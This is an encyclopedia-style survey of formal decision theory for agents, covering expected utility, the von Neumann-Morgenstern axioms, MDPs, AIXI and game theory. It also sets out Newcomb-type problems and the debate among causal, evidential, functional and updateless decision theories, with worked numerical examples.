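# Formal models of autonomous agents with other agents present and with uncertain or learned utility functions

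## The single-agent model and what it assumes

Decision theory is the formal study of choice. Decision theorists describe an agent (a person, a company or a computer program) by what it can do, what it believes and what it wants, then work out which choice best fits those beliefs and wants. Frank Ramsey sketched the modern form in 1926. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it a mathematical foundation in 1944, and Leonard Savage extended it in 1954 to agents who must supply their own probabilities. Economists, statisticians and AI researchers use it.

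The textbook model has a single agent that knows what it wants. Its environment may be uncertain, but nothing in it studies the agent or tries to predict its actions. These assumptions do not hold for many agents. A firm sets a price while its competitors try to forecast it. A program may have to deal with other programs that can read its source code. A household robot must serve its owner's wishes, which nobody has written down for it. Researchers have built formal models for such cases, mostly by keeping the textbook model and changing one part at a time.

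### One choice

A decision problem has options, states and outcomes. An option is something the agent can choose. A state is a way the world might be that the agent does not control, and an option together with a state gives an outcome. *Modelling Rational Agents*, the opening chapter of a philosophy course on rational choice, has the example of someone who finds a mushroom that is either a tasty paddy straw or a poisonous death cap. The options are to eat it or leave it. Beliefs enter as probabilities on the states, and wants enter as a utility function, which puts a number on each outcome:

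| | Paddy straw (0.8) | Death cap (0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Eat | satisfied: +1 | dead: −100 |
| Leave | hungry: −1 | hungry: −1 |

The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities in its row, weighted by the probabilities of the states:

EU(option) = Σ P(state) × U(outcome of the option in that state)

Eating the mushroom has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−100) = −19.2, and leaving it has an expected utility of −1. The forager chooses the option with the highest expected utility, so it goes hungry even though the mushroom is probably safe. Utility can represent anything the forager cares about, not just money or its own welfare. If it cares about who else gets to eat, the outcomes should include who eats, and their utilities should reflect that.

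The states in the table must be independent of the options, a condition that is easy to miss. The same chapter gives the example of a student who is deciding whether to study for an exam and draws up a table with the states "will pass" and "won't pass". Not studying looks better in both columns, because the result is the same and she has more fun. The reasoning fails because studying changes her chance of passing. A sound table would use states such as "passes only if she studies", which are facts about the exam and the student that her choice does not affect.

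### Where the numbers come from

If death were assigned −3 instead of −100, the order of the outcomes would be the same, with satisfied above hungry above dead, but the value of eating would be 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−3) = 0.2, which would beat leaving. An agent's ranking of sure outcomes is therefore not enough to apply the rule, because the numbers must also show how far apart the outcomes are.

Ramsey, and later von Neumann and Morgenstern, got that information from choices between gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry gives the example of a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We can offer her a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and vary the odds until she is indifferent between the lottery and a sure trip to Bangkok. If she is indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then Bangkok has utility 0.75 on a scale with Amsterdam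 at 0 and Cardiff at 1.

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem gives the conditions under which this procedure works for everything at once. There are four, and they concern the agent's preferences between lotteries:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries, if only to be indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
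- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, then a chance p of A (and otherwise C) is at least as good as a chance p of B (and otherwise C).

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks lotteries just as the agent does. The core of the proof in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in its section *Preferences and Utility*, is to define the utility of an outcome as the probability *p* that makes the agent indifferent between that outcome and a lottery giving the best outcome with probability *p* and the worst otherwise. Any lottery then reduces to one between the best and worst outcomes, and the agent prefers whichever lottery gives the best outcome the higher probability.

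The theorem is about agents who satisfy its conditions, and people often don't. The best-known example is from Maurice Allais in 1953. Many people prefer a sure $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No utility function fits both choices, because the first implies that 0.11 U($1m) is greater than 0.10 U($2.5m) + 0.01 U($0), and the second implies the reverse. Completeness is also disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry questions whether a reasonable agent must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. People have long disagreed about whether these are failures of people or of the axioms, and the question matters in practice when a machine tries to infer someone's utility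 function from their choices.

The theorem also fixes how much the numbers mean. The utility function is unique up to a positive rescaling and a shift: if U represents an agent's preferences, so does aU + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does. Take the mushroom again, double every utility and add 10. Satisfied becomes 12, hungry 8 and dead −190. Eating now comes to 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × (−190) = −28.4, and leaving comes to 8. Leaving still wins. It always will, because the probabilities add up to one, so the shift b moves both options by the same amount and drops out of the comparison:

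EU′(eat) − EU′(leave) = a × [EU(eat) − EU(leave)]

Replacing a utility function u with au + b, where a is positive, cannot change the sign of the difference in expected utility between two actions. A single agent's choices therefore don't depend on the zero and unit of its utility function, just as which of two days is warmer doesn't depend on whether we use Celsius or Fahrenheit. But this also means that two different utility functions have no common scale.

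### Many choices in a row

Most agents act repeatedly, observing what happens after each action. An agent's history is the record of its actions and observations so far, and a policy is a rule that gives an action for every history. This repeated choice can be treated as a single choice in which the options are whole policies, picked at the start, and the outcomes are whole histories. The theorem then applies as before, with a utility function on histories.

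Writing down a number for every possible history is impractical, so reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn by trial and error, uses a reward function, which assigns a number to each step. The utility is the sum of these rewards. Later rewards usually count for less, because they are multiplied by a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) proved that a reward that depends only on the latest step can express an agent's preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy the four conditions above and one more. Roughly, the extra condition is that putting the same first step before two possible futures must shrink the difference in utility between them by a factor that depends only on the step. In symbols, u(step, then future) = r(step) + γ(step) × u(future).

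A reward that depends only on the present situation cannot represent some ordinary preferences. Suppose a diner wants to eat at two different restaurants on two nights, in either order. Preferring "A then B" to "A then A" requires restaurant B to have the higher reward, but preferring "B then A" to "B then B" requires A to have the higher reward. Letting the reward also depend on last night's restaurant resolves the conflict, which amounts to counting that restaurant as part of the present situation.

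The standard model of step-by-step choice is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has states, actions and rewards, and the next state depends only on the current state and action. Unlike the states in the mushroom table, a state in an MDP changes over time, partly through what the agent does. Suppose the forager now owns a mushroom patch. Stripping it earns a reward of 5 and leaves it bare for good. Picking lightly earns 1 and leaves the patch full for tomorrow. With discount factor γ, picking lightly forever is worth 1 + γ + γ² + …, which is 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9 that is 10, so the forager should pick lightly. At γ = 0.7 it is about 3.3, so the forager should strip the patch today. The two options are equally good at γ = 0.8.

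Every standard MDP has an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state, and well-understood algorithms can find it. This is a large part of the model's appeal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) criticizes the field for having an agreed model of an environment, the MDP, but no agreed model of an agent. The criticism is fair, because the agent in an MDP is just whatever supplies the policy, with nothing inside it for anyone else to inspect or predict.

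In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the agent cannot observe the state directly. The forager can see whether there are mushrooms this morning, but not whether the fungus under the soil is alive. She starts at even odds. If a living patch is bare on 40% of mornings and a dead one is bare on all of them, then after one bare morning the probability that the patch is alive falls to (0.5 × 0.4)/(0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1), or about 0.29. She carries that probability forward and uses it to plan, as she used the visible state in the MDP. She can also benefit from acting just to learn something, such as by digging up a corner of the patch.

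The forager knew the rules by which patches live and die. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes an agent called AIXI that begins with no such knowledge. Its prior covers every environment that a computer program could generate. A program of length ℓ bits gets weight 2^(−ℓ), so an environment that takes ten bits fewer to describe starts out 1,024 times as probable. At each step, AIXI discards the programs that do not reproduce its history so far, then takes the first action of the policy with the highest weighted total reward across the remaining programs.

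No computer can run AIXI, because the calculation over all programs never finishes. Hutter's reduced version, limited to programs of length l and running time t, still needs computing time on the order of t × 2^l. Even the ideal version has limits, because no agent can do well in every environment. Hutter considers two environments in which the first action leads either to reward forever or to no reward forever, and the good action in one is the bad action in the other. AIXI is best read as the single-agent model with every limit on computation and nearly every assumption about the world removed.

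### Other agents

Game theory covers several agents who choose at once, each with a utility function of its own. For two players the standard device is a payoff table, and the most famous one is the Prisoner's Dilemma. The police question two partners in crime separately, and each can cooperate with the other by keeping quiet or defect by confessing. The first number in each cell is the utility of the player who picks the row:

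| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is a strategy that does best against the other players' given strategies. Here defecting is the best response to cooperation (5 rather than 3) and to defection (1 rather than 0), so it is also the best response to any mixture of the two. If the other player cooperates with probability p, cooperating yields 3p on average and defecting yields 5p + (1 − p), which is 1 + p more. Both players therefore defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

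Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium, provided the players can randomise. Many games have several, and the definition does not determine which one to expect.

The payoff table assumes that all players know each other's utilities. In most real interactions utilities are private. John Harsanyi modeled this in the late 1960s by giving each player a type, which represents whatever that player knows and the others don't. Suppose some players feel guilty about exploiting a cooperator, which lowers their payoff for doing so from 5 to 2. The rest have the ordinary payoffs and always defect. Let q be the probability that the other player is of the guilty type, and suppose that guilty types cooperate.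 A guilty player then expects 3q from cooperating and 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q from defecting, so cooperating is a best response if q is at least one half. Below that, guilty players defect, even though they would willingly cooperate with each other.

Models usually derive q from a common prior, a single probability distribution over everyone's types. All players know this prior, and each updates it after learning their own type. This is a strong assumption, because expected utility theory allows two players to start with different opinions about how common guilt is.

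A game with several players can still be described from one player's point of view. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) does this in general form by holding the other agents' policies fixed and treating them as part of a personal environment that one agent faces alone. This works as long as the other agents' policies don't change. When they learn as well, the personal environment changes, and learning methods that assume a stable environment lead to poor choices, especially where the agents' interests partly conflict. Another problem is that the other agents may be basing their behaviour on predictions of this agent.

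### Five assumptions

The model so far rests on five assumptions, and each of them can fail without the others.

1. The agent's options are independent of what others believe about it. The sum for the Prisoner's Dilemma used the same p in both rows. If the other player is an exact copy of the agent, or predicts it well, then cooperation tends to meet cooperation and defection tends to meet defection, and it is no longer obvious that one p will do.

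2. The environment does not model the agent. Hutter's formal set-up makes this literal: agent and environment are two machines that exchange symbols, and neither can read the other's working memory. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call such agents dualistic, because they stand outside the world they act on, like a player in front of a video game. AIXI cannot even count itself among the environments it considers, since they are all computable and it is not. Repairing that takes an extra device called a reflective oracle.

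3. The agent knows its utility function. The forager was unsure about the mushroom and never about how bad hunger is. All of her uncertainty sat in the columns of the table, and none of it in the numbers in the cells.

4. The utility function belongs to one party. A robot that works for a family has several people's preferences to serve, and they will not always agree about dinner.

5. The agent's actions cannot change the utility function. Eating the mushroom may kill the forager, but it will not give her a taste for poison. An agent that learns its goal from people's reactions is in a different position, because what it does can affect the reactions, and through them the goal it ends up with.

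## Options when others predict or copy the agent

When the forager asks what would happen if she ate the mushroom, the question has one clear meaning. She imagines changing her action and keeps everything else fixed, including whether the mushroom is a death cap. But if someone has predicted her choice and acted on the prediction, asking what would happen if she chose differently has two natural readings. She can keep the prediction as it was, or she can imagine a prediction that matches the new choice. These readings can lead to opposite decisions.

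### Newcomb's problem and the near-copy

The philosopher Robert Nozick made the ambiguity famous in 1969 with Newcomb's problem. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), a transparent box A holds $1,000 and an opaque box B holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already filled the boxes and left. She put the million in B if and only if she expected the agent to take only B.

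Let utility be money. If the agent treats her choice as evidence of what the predictor foresaw, the sums are:

one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000

two boxes: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000

If she instead holds the contents of B fixed, B is full with some probability p that doesn't depend on her choice. Taking one box is then worth $1,000,000p and taking both is worth $1,000,000p + $1,000, so taking both is better by $1,000 for every value of p.

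In Newcomb's problem, evidential and causal reasoning can disagree even when the predictor is much less than 99% accurate. If she is right with probability r, the evidential expected payoff is 1,000,000r for taking one box and 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − r) for taking both. These are equal at r = 0.5005. Evidential reasoning favours taking one box only above that accuracy, while causal reasoning always favours taking both.

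A copy of the agent can take the place of the predictor. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, point out that people copy software all the time, though few humans ever face a copy of themselves, so two owners may well send near-copies of one program to deal with each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the previous section, if the near-copy makes the same choice as the agent with probability r, cooperating has an expected payoff of 3r and defecting has one of r + 5(1 − r) = 5 − 4r. Cooperating is better when r exceeds 5/7, or about 0.71. At r = 0.9, it yields 2.7 and defecting yields 1.4. An agent that holds the copy's choice fixed still gains by defecting, as before.

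The crossing point depends on the payoffs. Yudkowsky and Soares give the twins $1,000,000 each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets $1,001,000 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. With those payoffs, the crossing point is again 0.5005. The values match because, as David Lewis argued in 1979, the twin dilemma is Newcomb's problem in another form, with each twin serving as the other's predictor.

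### Four ways to connect an option to an outcome

The rival theories all keep expected utility. Each one ranks options by

EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o) × U(o)

where the hooked arrow stands for "if the agent chose a, outcome o would follow". They disagree about the arrow. Write x for what the agent has observed.

- Causal decision theory (CDT) picks the action a that maximises Σ P(o | do(a), x) × U(o). The term do(a), from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means setting the action by hand and recalculating only what the action causes.
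- Evidential decision theory (EDT) picks the action a that maximises Σ P(o | a, x) × U(o). This is ordinary conditional probability: how likely is o, given the news that the agent does a?
- Functional decision theory (FDT) picks the action a that maximises Σ P(o | do(F(x) = a)) × U(o). Here F is the mathematical function that the agent computes when it decides. The agent supposes that F returns a on input x, and recalculates everything that depends on F, including other people's predictions of it.
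- Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, picks the policy π that maximises Σ P(o | π) × U(o). The probabilities are those the agent had before observing anything.

The first three give the same answer in an ordinary problem, where the agent's action correlates only with things it causes. They give different answers when someone else is predicting what the agent will do.

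### Causal and evidential reasoning

The best argument for causal decision theory (CDT) comes from Newcomb's problem. The predictor has already either put the million in the box or left it out, so the agent's choice can't change that, and taking both boxes gets $1,000 more either way. Causal decision theorists accept that people who take both boxes usually end up with less money than people who take one, but reply that the predictor has chosen to reward irrational people.

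That answer is harder to accept because CDT agents don't themselves stand by two-boxing. If a CDT agent is offered a binding contract to take one box before the prediction is made, it will sign, because signing causes the box to be full. For the same reason, it will rewrite itself to stop following CDT in future problems of this kind, but will keep following CDT in those where the prediction has already been made. Some causal theorists accept this inconsistency over time. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think a theory can be the right account of rational choice if following it leads agents to abandon it.

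*ECL potential objections and FAQ* discusses Arif Ahmed's case against CDT, which involves no predictor. You must take one of two bets on P, the claim that the world's past determined that you would choose Bet 2. Bet 1 wins $10 if P is true and loses $1 if it is false. Bet 2 wins $1 if P is true and loses $10 if it is false. Bet 1 pays more whether P is true or false, so on Ahmed's reading a causal theorist must take it. But in a deterministic world, everyone who takes Bet 1 loses $1 and everyone who takes Bet 2 wins $1. The same discussion includes the reply that taking Bet 2 in effect causes P to be true. This would let a causal theorist choose Bet 2, but it requires causation backwards in time, which is odd for a causal theorist to accept.

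EDT is simple, since it needs only probabilities and utilities and no separate account of what causes what. Its followers also get rich in Newcomb's problem. The usual objection is the smoking lesion. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a hidden lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer, against 1% of everyone else. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000. If nine in ten smokers and one in ten non-smokers have the lesion, a smoker has a 10.8% chance of escaping the cancer and a non-smoker has an 89.2% chance. The evidential expected utilities are then 109,000 for smoking and 892,000 for refraining. The EDT agent therefore gives up a harmless pleasure because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, even though refraining can't change whether she has it.

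It is uncertain how much the smoking lesion problem counts against evidential decision theory. Defenders of the theory reply that an agent's urge to smoke is already evidence that she has the lesion, and that smoking adds no more. Abram Demski argues in *Coherent Care* that the example itself is defective. An agent who knows she follows causal decision theory will smoke whether or not she has the lesion, so the stated correlation between smoking and the lesion is either false or doesn't apply to her, and the problem as described can't include such an agent.

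EDT does worse in a variant of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent and the predictor fills box B only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. An EDT agent who sees a full box B takes both, since her choice gives her no further evidence about what B contains. The predictor foresees this and leaves B empty. The agent would have done better blindfolded, and before the predictor decides, the agent would pay for the blindfold. Lewis complained in 1981 that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational". Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with this criticism of EDT but think Lewis should not have based it on the ordinary Newcomb problem, where several rivals of EDT also favour taking one box.

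### Functional decision theory and its critics

Yudkowsky and Soares wanted a single rule that takes one box in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the smoking lesion problem. Their rule, functional decision theory (FDT), relies on a relation they call subjunctive dependence. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048 because they compute the same sum, though neither affects the other. A good predictor is related to the agent in the same way, because the predictor works out what the agent's decision function returns, while a lesion computes nothing. So when an FDT agent imagines deciding differently, she imagines the prediction changing too, but not whether she has the lesion.

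The rule also does well in Parfit's hitchhiker, where both older theories do badly. A driver finds an agent dying in the desert and offers a lift in return for $1,000, payable in town. The driver can't enforce the deal but can tell with 99% accuracy whether the agent is lying, and being left behind is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. Once in town, CDT and EDT agents would see no reason to pay, so they can't honestly promise to, and their expected loss is $990,000. An agent who would pay has an expected loss of 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000, or $10,990. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) brought the theory into the *Journal of Philosophy*, with new counterexamples to both older theories.

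Academic philosophers have mostly been unpersuaded by functional decision theory (FDT). Wolfgang Schwarz refereed *Functional Decision Theory* for a journal and later published his objections. His *On Functional Decision Theory* calls the theory's recommendations "insane". Suppose a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer would save you from ruin. An FDT agent refuses to pay, because blackmailers who foresee refusal don't bother to make threats. Schwarz answers that you are already being blackmailed and can't now choose not to be. He adds a case in which FDT agents live worse lives. An FDT agent knows that having children will make him miserable, and believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he values existing, so he has children and is miserable.

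*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) gives a stark example called Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, put the bomb in Left because she predicted the agent would take Right, and she wrote a note saying so. An agent following functional decision theory (FDT) takes Left, because if its decision function returned "Left", the predictor's simulation of it would have returned "Left" too, and there would be no bomb. MacAskill objects that an agent who knows exactly what each option will bring should take the better one, here Right.

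Demski replied under the critique by asking how people come to be in front of these boxes. Evaluated before the prediction, a policy of taking Left leads to burning once in 10²⁴ cases, while a policy of taking Right means paying $100 nearly every time, so Left is better for anyone who values her life at less than 10²⁶ dollars. Another commenter noticed that the story doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw. If the simulation saw no bomb, the agent can adopt the policy "Left if there is no bomb, Right if there is" and never burn. If the simulation saw a bomb too, there is a real dispute about whether to evaluate the choice from before the prediction or from the moment the agent chooses. Yudkowsky and Soares evaluate it from before the prediction when they claim that FDT agents get more utility. Schwarz is right that, evaluated from the moment of choice, a CDT agent does better in every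 one of these situations she actually reaches.

Defenders also limit the claim to "fair" problems, in which payoffs depend on what the agent does and not on which theory it follows. They need some such limit because a tyrant could punish the followers of any theory. MacAskill complains that nobody has precisely defined which problems are fair.

MacAskill's argument about algorithms is a more serious objection than Bomb, because it applies to the cases that FDT was built for. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English two. She isn't running the agent's algorithm, so on a natural reading an FDT agent should ignore the correlation and take both boxes. Even when the predictor uses a simulation, it can be unclear whether two machines run the same algorithm. A foreign calculator might put a minus sign before every positive answer and none before a negative one.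 Whether it does the same sum as ours depends on what the minus sign means there. MacAskill concludes that without an account of which things depend on the agent's function, FDT is a "promissory note". Yudkowsky and Soares concede much of this. Their formula needs a graph of such dependencies, and how to obtain one is perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

Both critics propose simpler ways to get cooperation. Schwarz would keep CDT and change the utility function. If each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma adds the other's payoff to her own, cooperating is worth 6 against a cooperator and 5 against a defector, while defecting is worth 5 and 2, so a CDT agent cooperates. MacAskill would apply CDT to character as well as to acts, so defecting can be the right act even when being a cooperator is the right character to have. Schwarz's agent still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem,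 which he thinks hardly ever arises. That seems fair for people, but it is less reassuring for software that interacts with copies of itself.

According to Conitzer and Oesterheld, philosophers have given few hints about how a learning program could come to follow one decision theory or another. They cite a 2021 result by Bell and colleagues that the softmax Q-learner, a common kind of reinforcement learner, behaves more like a CDT agent.

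### Supposing that a program does what it does not

FDT requires supposing that the agent's decision function returns an output it does not in fact return. The function's output on a given input is a mathematical fact, so if it returns "one box", supposing that it returns "two boxes" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Such suppositions are called logical counterfactuals. Schwarz points out that in ordinary logic everything follows from a falsehood, so if the function returned "two boxes", box B would be both empty and full. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason sensibly about unproved statements that may turn out to be contradictory, so some workable method must exist, but nobody has yet given a satisfactory account of one.

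This problem also affects agents that don't use FDT. Any agent that knows its own program well enough can work out what it will do, and must then assess options it knows it won't take. An EDT agent calculates P(o | a) by dividing the probability of o and a together by the probability of a. If it is certain that it won't do a, both probabilities are zero and P(o | a) is undefined.

*Embedded Agency* shows how badly this can go, using a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The agent is a program that knows its own source code and the code of its small universe, which pays out whatever the agent takes. It searches for proofs about the consequences of each option. If it finds a proof that the $5 pays more than the $10, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10 by default. Now consider this sentence:

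S: if the agent takes $5 it gets 5, and if the agent takes $10 it gets 0.

1. Suppose there is a proof of S. The agent, searching long enough, finds it, compares 5 with 0 and takes the $5.
2. The first half of S is then true, because the agent took $5 and got 5.
3. The second half is true as well. The agent didn't take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.
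4. So a proof of S would make S true, and the agent can prove this much about itself.
5. Löb's theorem holds that whenever a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S. Therefore S is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Each step is valid, and more thinking doesn't help the agent. It takes the smaller bill because it has proved that the larger one is worthless, and the proof works only because the agent takes the smaller bill.

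The obvious repairs all fail in some cases. One is to have the agent search through short proofs first and act on the first proof it finds about what both options pay, whichever option that favours. The agent then takes the $10 in this simple universe, but in one that is harder to predict, the misleading proof can be the shortest. Another repair is to give the agent some doubt about its own hardware. But a robot that always turns left, and thinks it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, will expect right turns to end badly, whatever is down that road. A third is to have the agent occasionally try each option at random and learn from the results. This works for the two bills but fails in Newcomb's problem when the predictor forecasts the agent's usual choice and can't foresee the random ones. The random choices show that the contents of box B don't vary with the choice,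 so the agent learns to take both boxes.

Another approach is to include the dependencies in the model from the start. Meulemans and colleagues describe agents that have a probability distribution over the ways their own policies and the rest of the universe might be linked. The agents use this distribution to work out how others would respond to actions the agents never take. This always gives a definite answer, but its accuracy depends on the distribution, much as the accuracy of an FDT agent's answer depends on its graph.

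Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, tries a version of EDT. Cole Wyeth's agent resembles AIXI, except that it predicts its own actions along with everything else instead of treating them as inputs from outside. At each step, after history h, it takes the action a that maximises

E[discounted future reward | h, a]

and leaves its later actions to be predicted like any other event. AIXI's prior leaves out AIXI itself, so Wyeth uses one built with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that allows agents to predict others as powerful as themselves. The prior gives every finite history some positive probability, so the agent never divides by zero. What it comes to believe about actions it has become almost certain not to take is an open question.

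Because the agent doesn't assume that it controls its future actions, it can learn that a radioactive room scrambles its circuits and stay out. AIXI would keep going back in, each time planning to behave properly. But the same uncertainty can make the agent too cautious. Wyeth describes a good swimmer who wants to reach the next island but could also choose to sink once in the water. An agent that isn't sure it will swim may never jump in. Wyeth offered a theorem that an agent with enough trust in itself acts almost optimally, but he has since marked the proof as broken and doubts that the result is true as stated. He has not yet studied how the agent plays against copies of itself.

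### Choosing the policy in advance

Wyeth's *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* (2025) describes a problem in which a perfect predictor flips a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor offers the agent $10. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $1,000, but only if the agent would have refused the $10 on tails. Before the flip, the policy of refusing is worth 0.5 × 1,000 = $500 and the policy of accepting is worth 0.5 × 10 = $5. Once the coin lands tails, the agent can no longer get the $1,000, so refusing only loses it $10. A UDT agent still refuses, because it follows the policy that was worth more before the flip. In the better-known counterfactual mugging, the predictor asks for money on tails instead of offering it, and the reasoning is the same.

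A UDT agent still uses evidence, because its policy can specify different actions for different observations. MacAskill objected that someone who used to prefer avocado sandwiches and has since learned that she prefers hummus would have to follow her prior and order avocado. Demski answered that the best policy under her prior is to order whichever she turns out to like. When a UDT agent adds up the value of a policy, it still includes the branches that didn't happen.

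Such an agent is appealing because it never wishes it had bound itself earlier, since it already acts as it would have bound itself to act. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a 2026 post about the school of thought that developed on the online forum LessWrong, recommends thinking of this as cooperating with your past self. That makes paying after the coin lands tails sound less absurd, although a critic can still ask why the past self's preferences should count.

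Wyeth accepts that a capable agent would rewrite itself to be updateless about future events, but he denies that designers should build it that way from the start. A newly built UDT agent with a very broad prior would make sacrifices for the sake of universes that its designers already know aren't real, and no later evidence would stop it. He wants agents to keep updating at least until they know what we know. The objection is strong because an updateless agent's behaviour depends so heavily on its prior. Demski, who favours UDT, also concedes in *Coherent Care* that although a suitably posed problem always has an optimal updateless policy, someone has to supply the prior, whereas CDT and EDT agents need only their present beliefs. It is also unclear how much mathematics a prior should contain. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* considers a version of counterfactual mugging in which the parity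 of a distant digit of pi replaces the coin, so an agent that can calculate the digit knows that one of the two branches was never possible.

### Who commits first

When several agents choose policies in advance, they face a problem that a single agent doesn't. Suppose two agents must divide $10, and each can demand $7 or $3. If both demand $3, they share the remaining $4, and if both demand $7, they get nothing.

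| | Other demands 7 | Other demands 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand 7 | 0, 0 | 7, 3 |
| Demand 3 | 3, 7 | 5, 5 |

The best response to a demand for $7 is to ask for $3. An agent that visibly commits to demanding $7 therefore gets it from anyone who sees the commitment and responds sensibly, so each agent wants to be the one that commits. Daniel Kokotajlo called this situation a commitment race in 2019.

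An updateless agent can enter a commitment race without moving first in time, by adopting the policy "demand $7 whatever I observe". Let q be its prior probability that the other agent will demand $3. Demanding $7 is worth 7q and demanding $3 is worth 5q + 3(1 − q), so demanding $7 is better if q is above 0.6. If both agents have priors above 0.6, both demand $7 and get nothing. Seeing the other's commitment doesn't help, since each has adopted a policy of not responding to it. An agent that updated on that commitment would have demanded $3 and received it.

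In a race to commit first, an agent also gains an advantage by committing before it thinks about the other at all, because an agent that works out what the other will do may discover a commitment and find it best to yield. But this is when the agent knows least about whether its commitment is wise. Blackmail has the same structure. Refusing to pay deters a blackmailer who predicts the refusal and responds to it, but not one who has committed to carrying out threats regardless, and then the refuser is ruined. An agent can make a more careful commitment, such as demanding $7 only from those who would yield and $3 from everyone else, but it then needs some way to verify the other's policy, for instance by reading its program.

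Demski claims optimality for UDT only in single-player problems. These problems specify how the world responds to each policy, so the agent can look for the policy with the best response. When the other player is also updateless, its response is a policy it chose based on what it expects of the first agent, so neither can finish the calculation without predicting the other.

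## Forecasting agents who are forecasting you

In Matching Pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The matcher wins if the sides are the same, and the mismatcher wins if they differ.

| | Mismatcher shows heads | Mismatcher shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Matcher shows heads | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Matcher shows tails | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The matcher wants to show whatever the mismatcher shows, so she has to forecast him. He will show the opposite of what he expects her to show, so her forecast has to include his forecast of her, which includes her forecast of him, and so on. If both players are programs and each tries to forecast the other by running it, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and neither finishes. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) compare this to the scene in *The Princess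 Bride* where Vizzini tries to work out which cup holds the poison by reasoning about what Westley will think Vizzini thinks.

The game has one Nash equilibrium, in which both players show heads half the time. But it is unclear why a player with her own beliefs about her opponent would play it. Someone who has watched an opponent at rock-paper-scissors choose rock most of the time has a good reason to choose paper. To justify the equilibrium, we would need to show that players who start with beliefs about each other and revise them as they play end up playing it.

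### Types and levels

Harsanyi's types can include beliefs as well as payoffs. Suppose some players in the Prisoner's Dilemma feel guilty about exploiting a cooperator. A guilty player thinks the other player is guilty with probability 0.7, while an ordinary player thinks the probability is 0.4. A guilty player doesn't know which estimate the other player has of her, but on average she expects it to be 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.61. The same two probabilities also determine what she believes about the other player's beliefs about her beliefs, and so on to any depth.

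But the table doesn't determine what anyone does. With these beliefs, guilty players do best to match what they expect other guilty players to do, whether that is cooperating or defecting. The usual treatment is to pick an equilibrium and assume that everyone knows how each type behaves in it. This ends the regress by assuming that the players' forecasts already agree.

In *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005) object that a game can have many equilibria, and that an equilibrium gives no guidance to an agent that expects the others to depart from it. Their alternative is the interactive POMDP, in which the hidden state includes both the physical world, as in an ordinary POMDP, and a model of the other agent's beliefs, preferences and powers of observation. After each step, the agent uses this model to predict what the other agent did,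 and works out how both actions changed the world. It then considers what the other agent may have observed, and updates that agent's modelled beliefs along with its own. The agents cannot observe each other's beliefs directly, and can influence them only through what the other observes.

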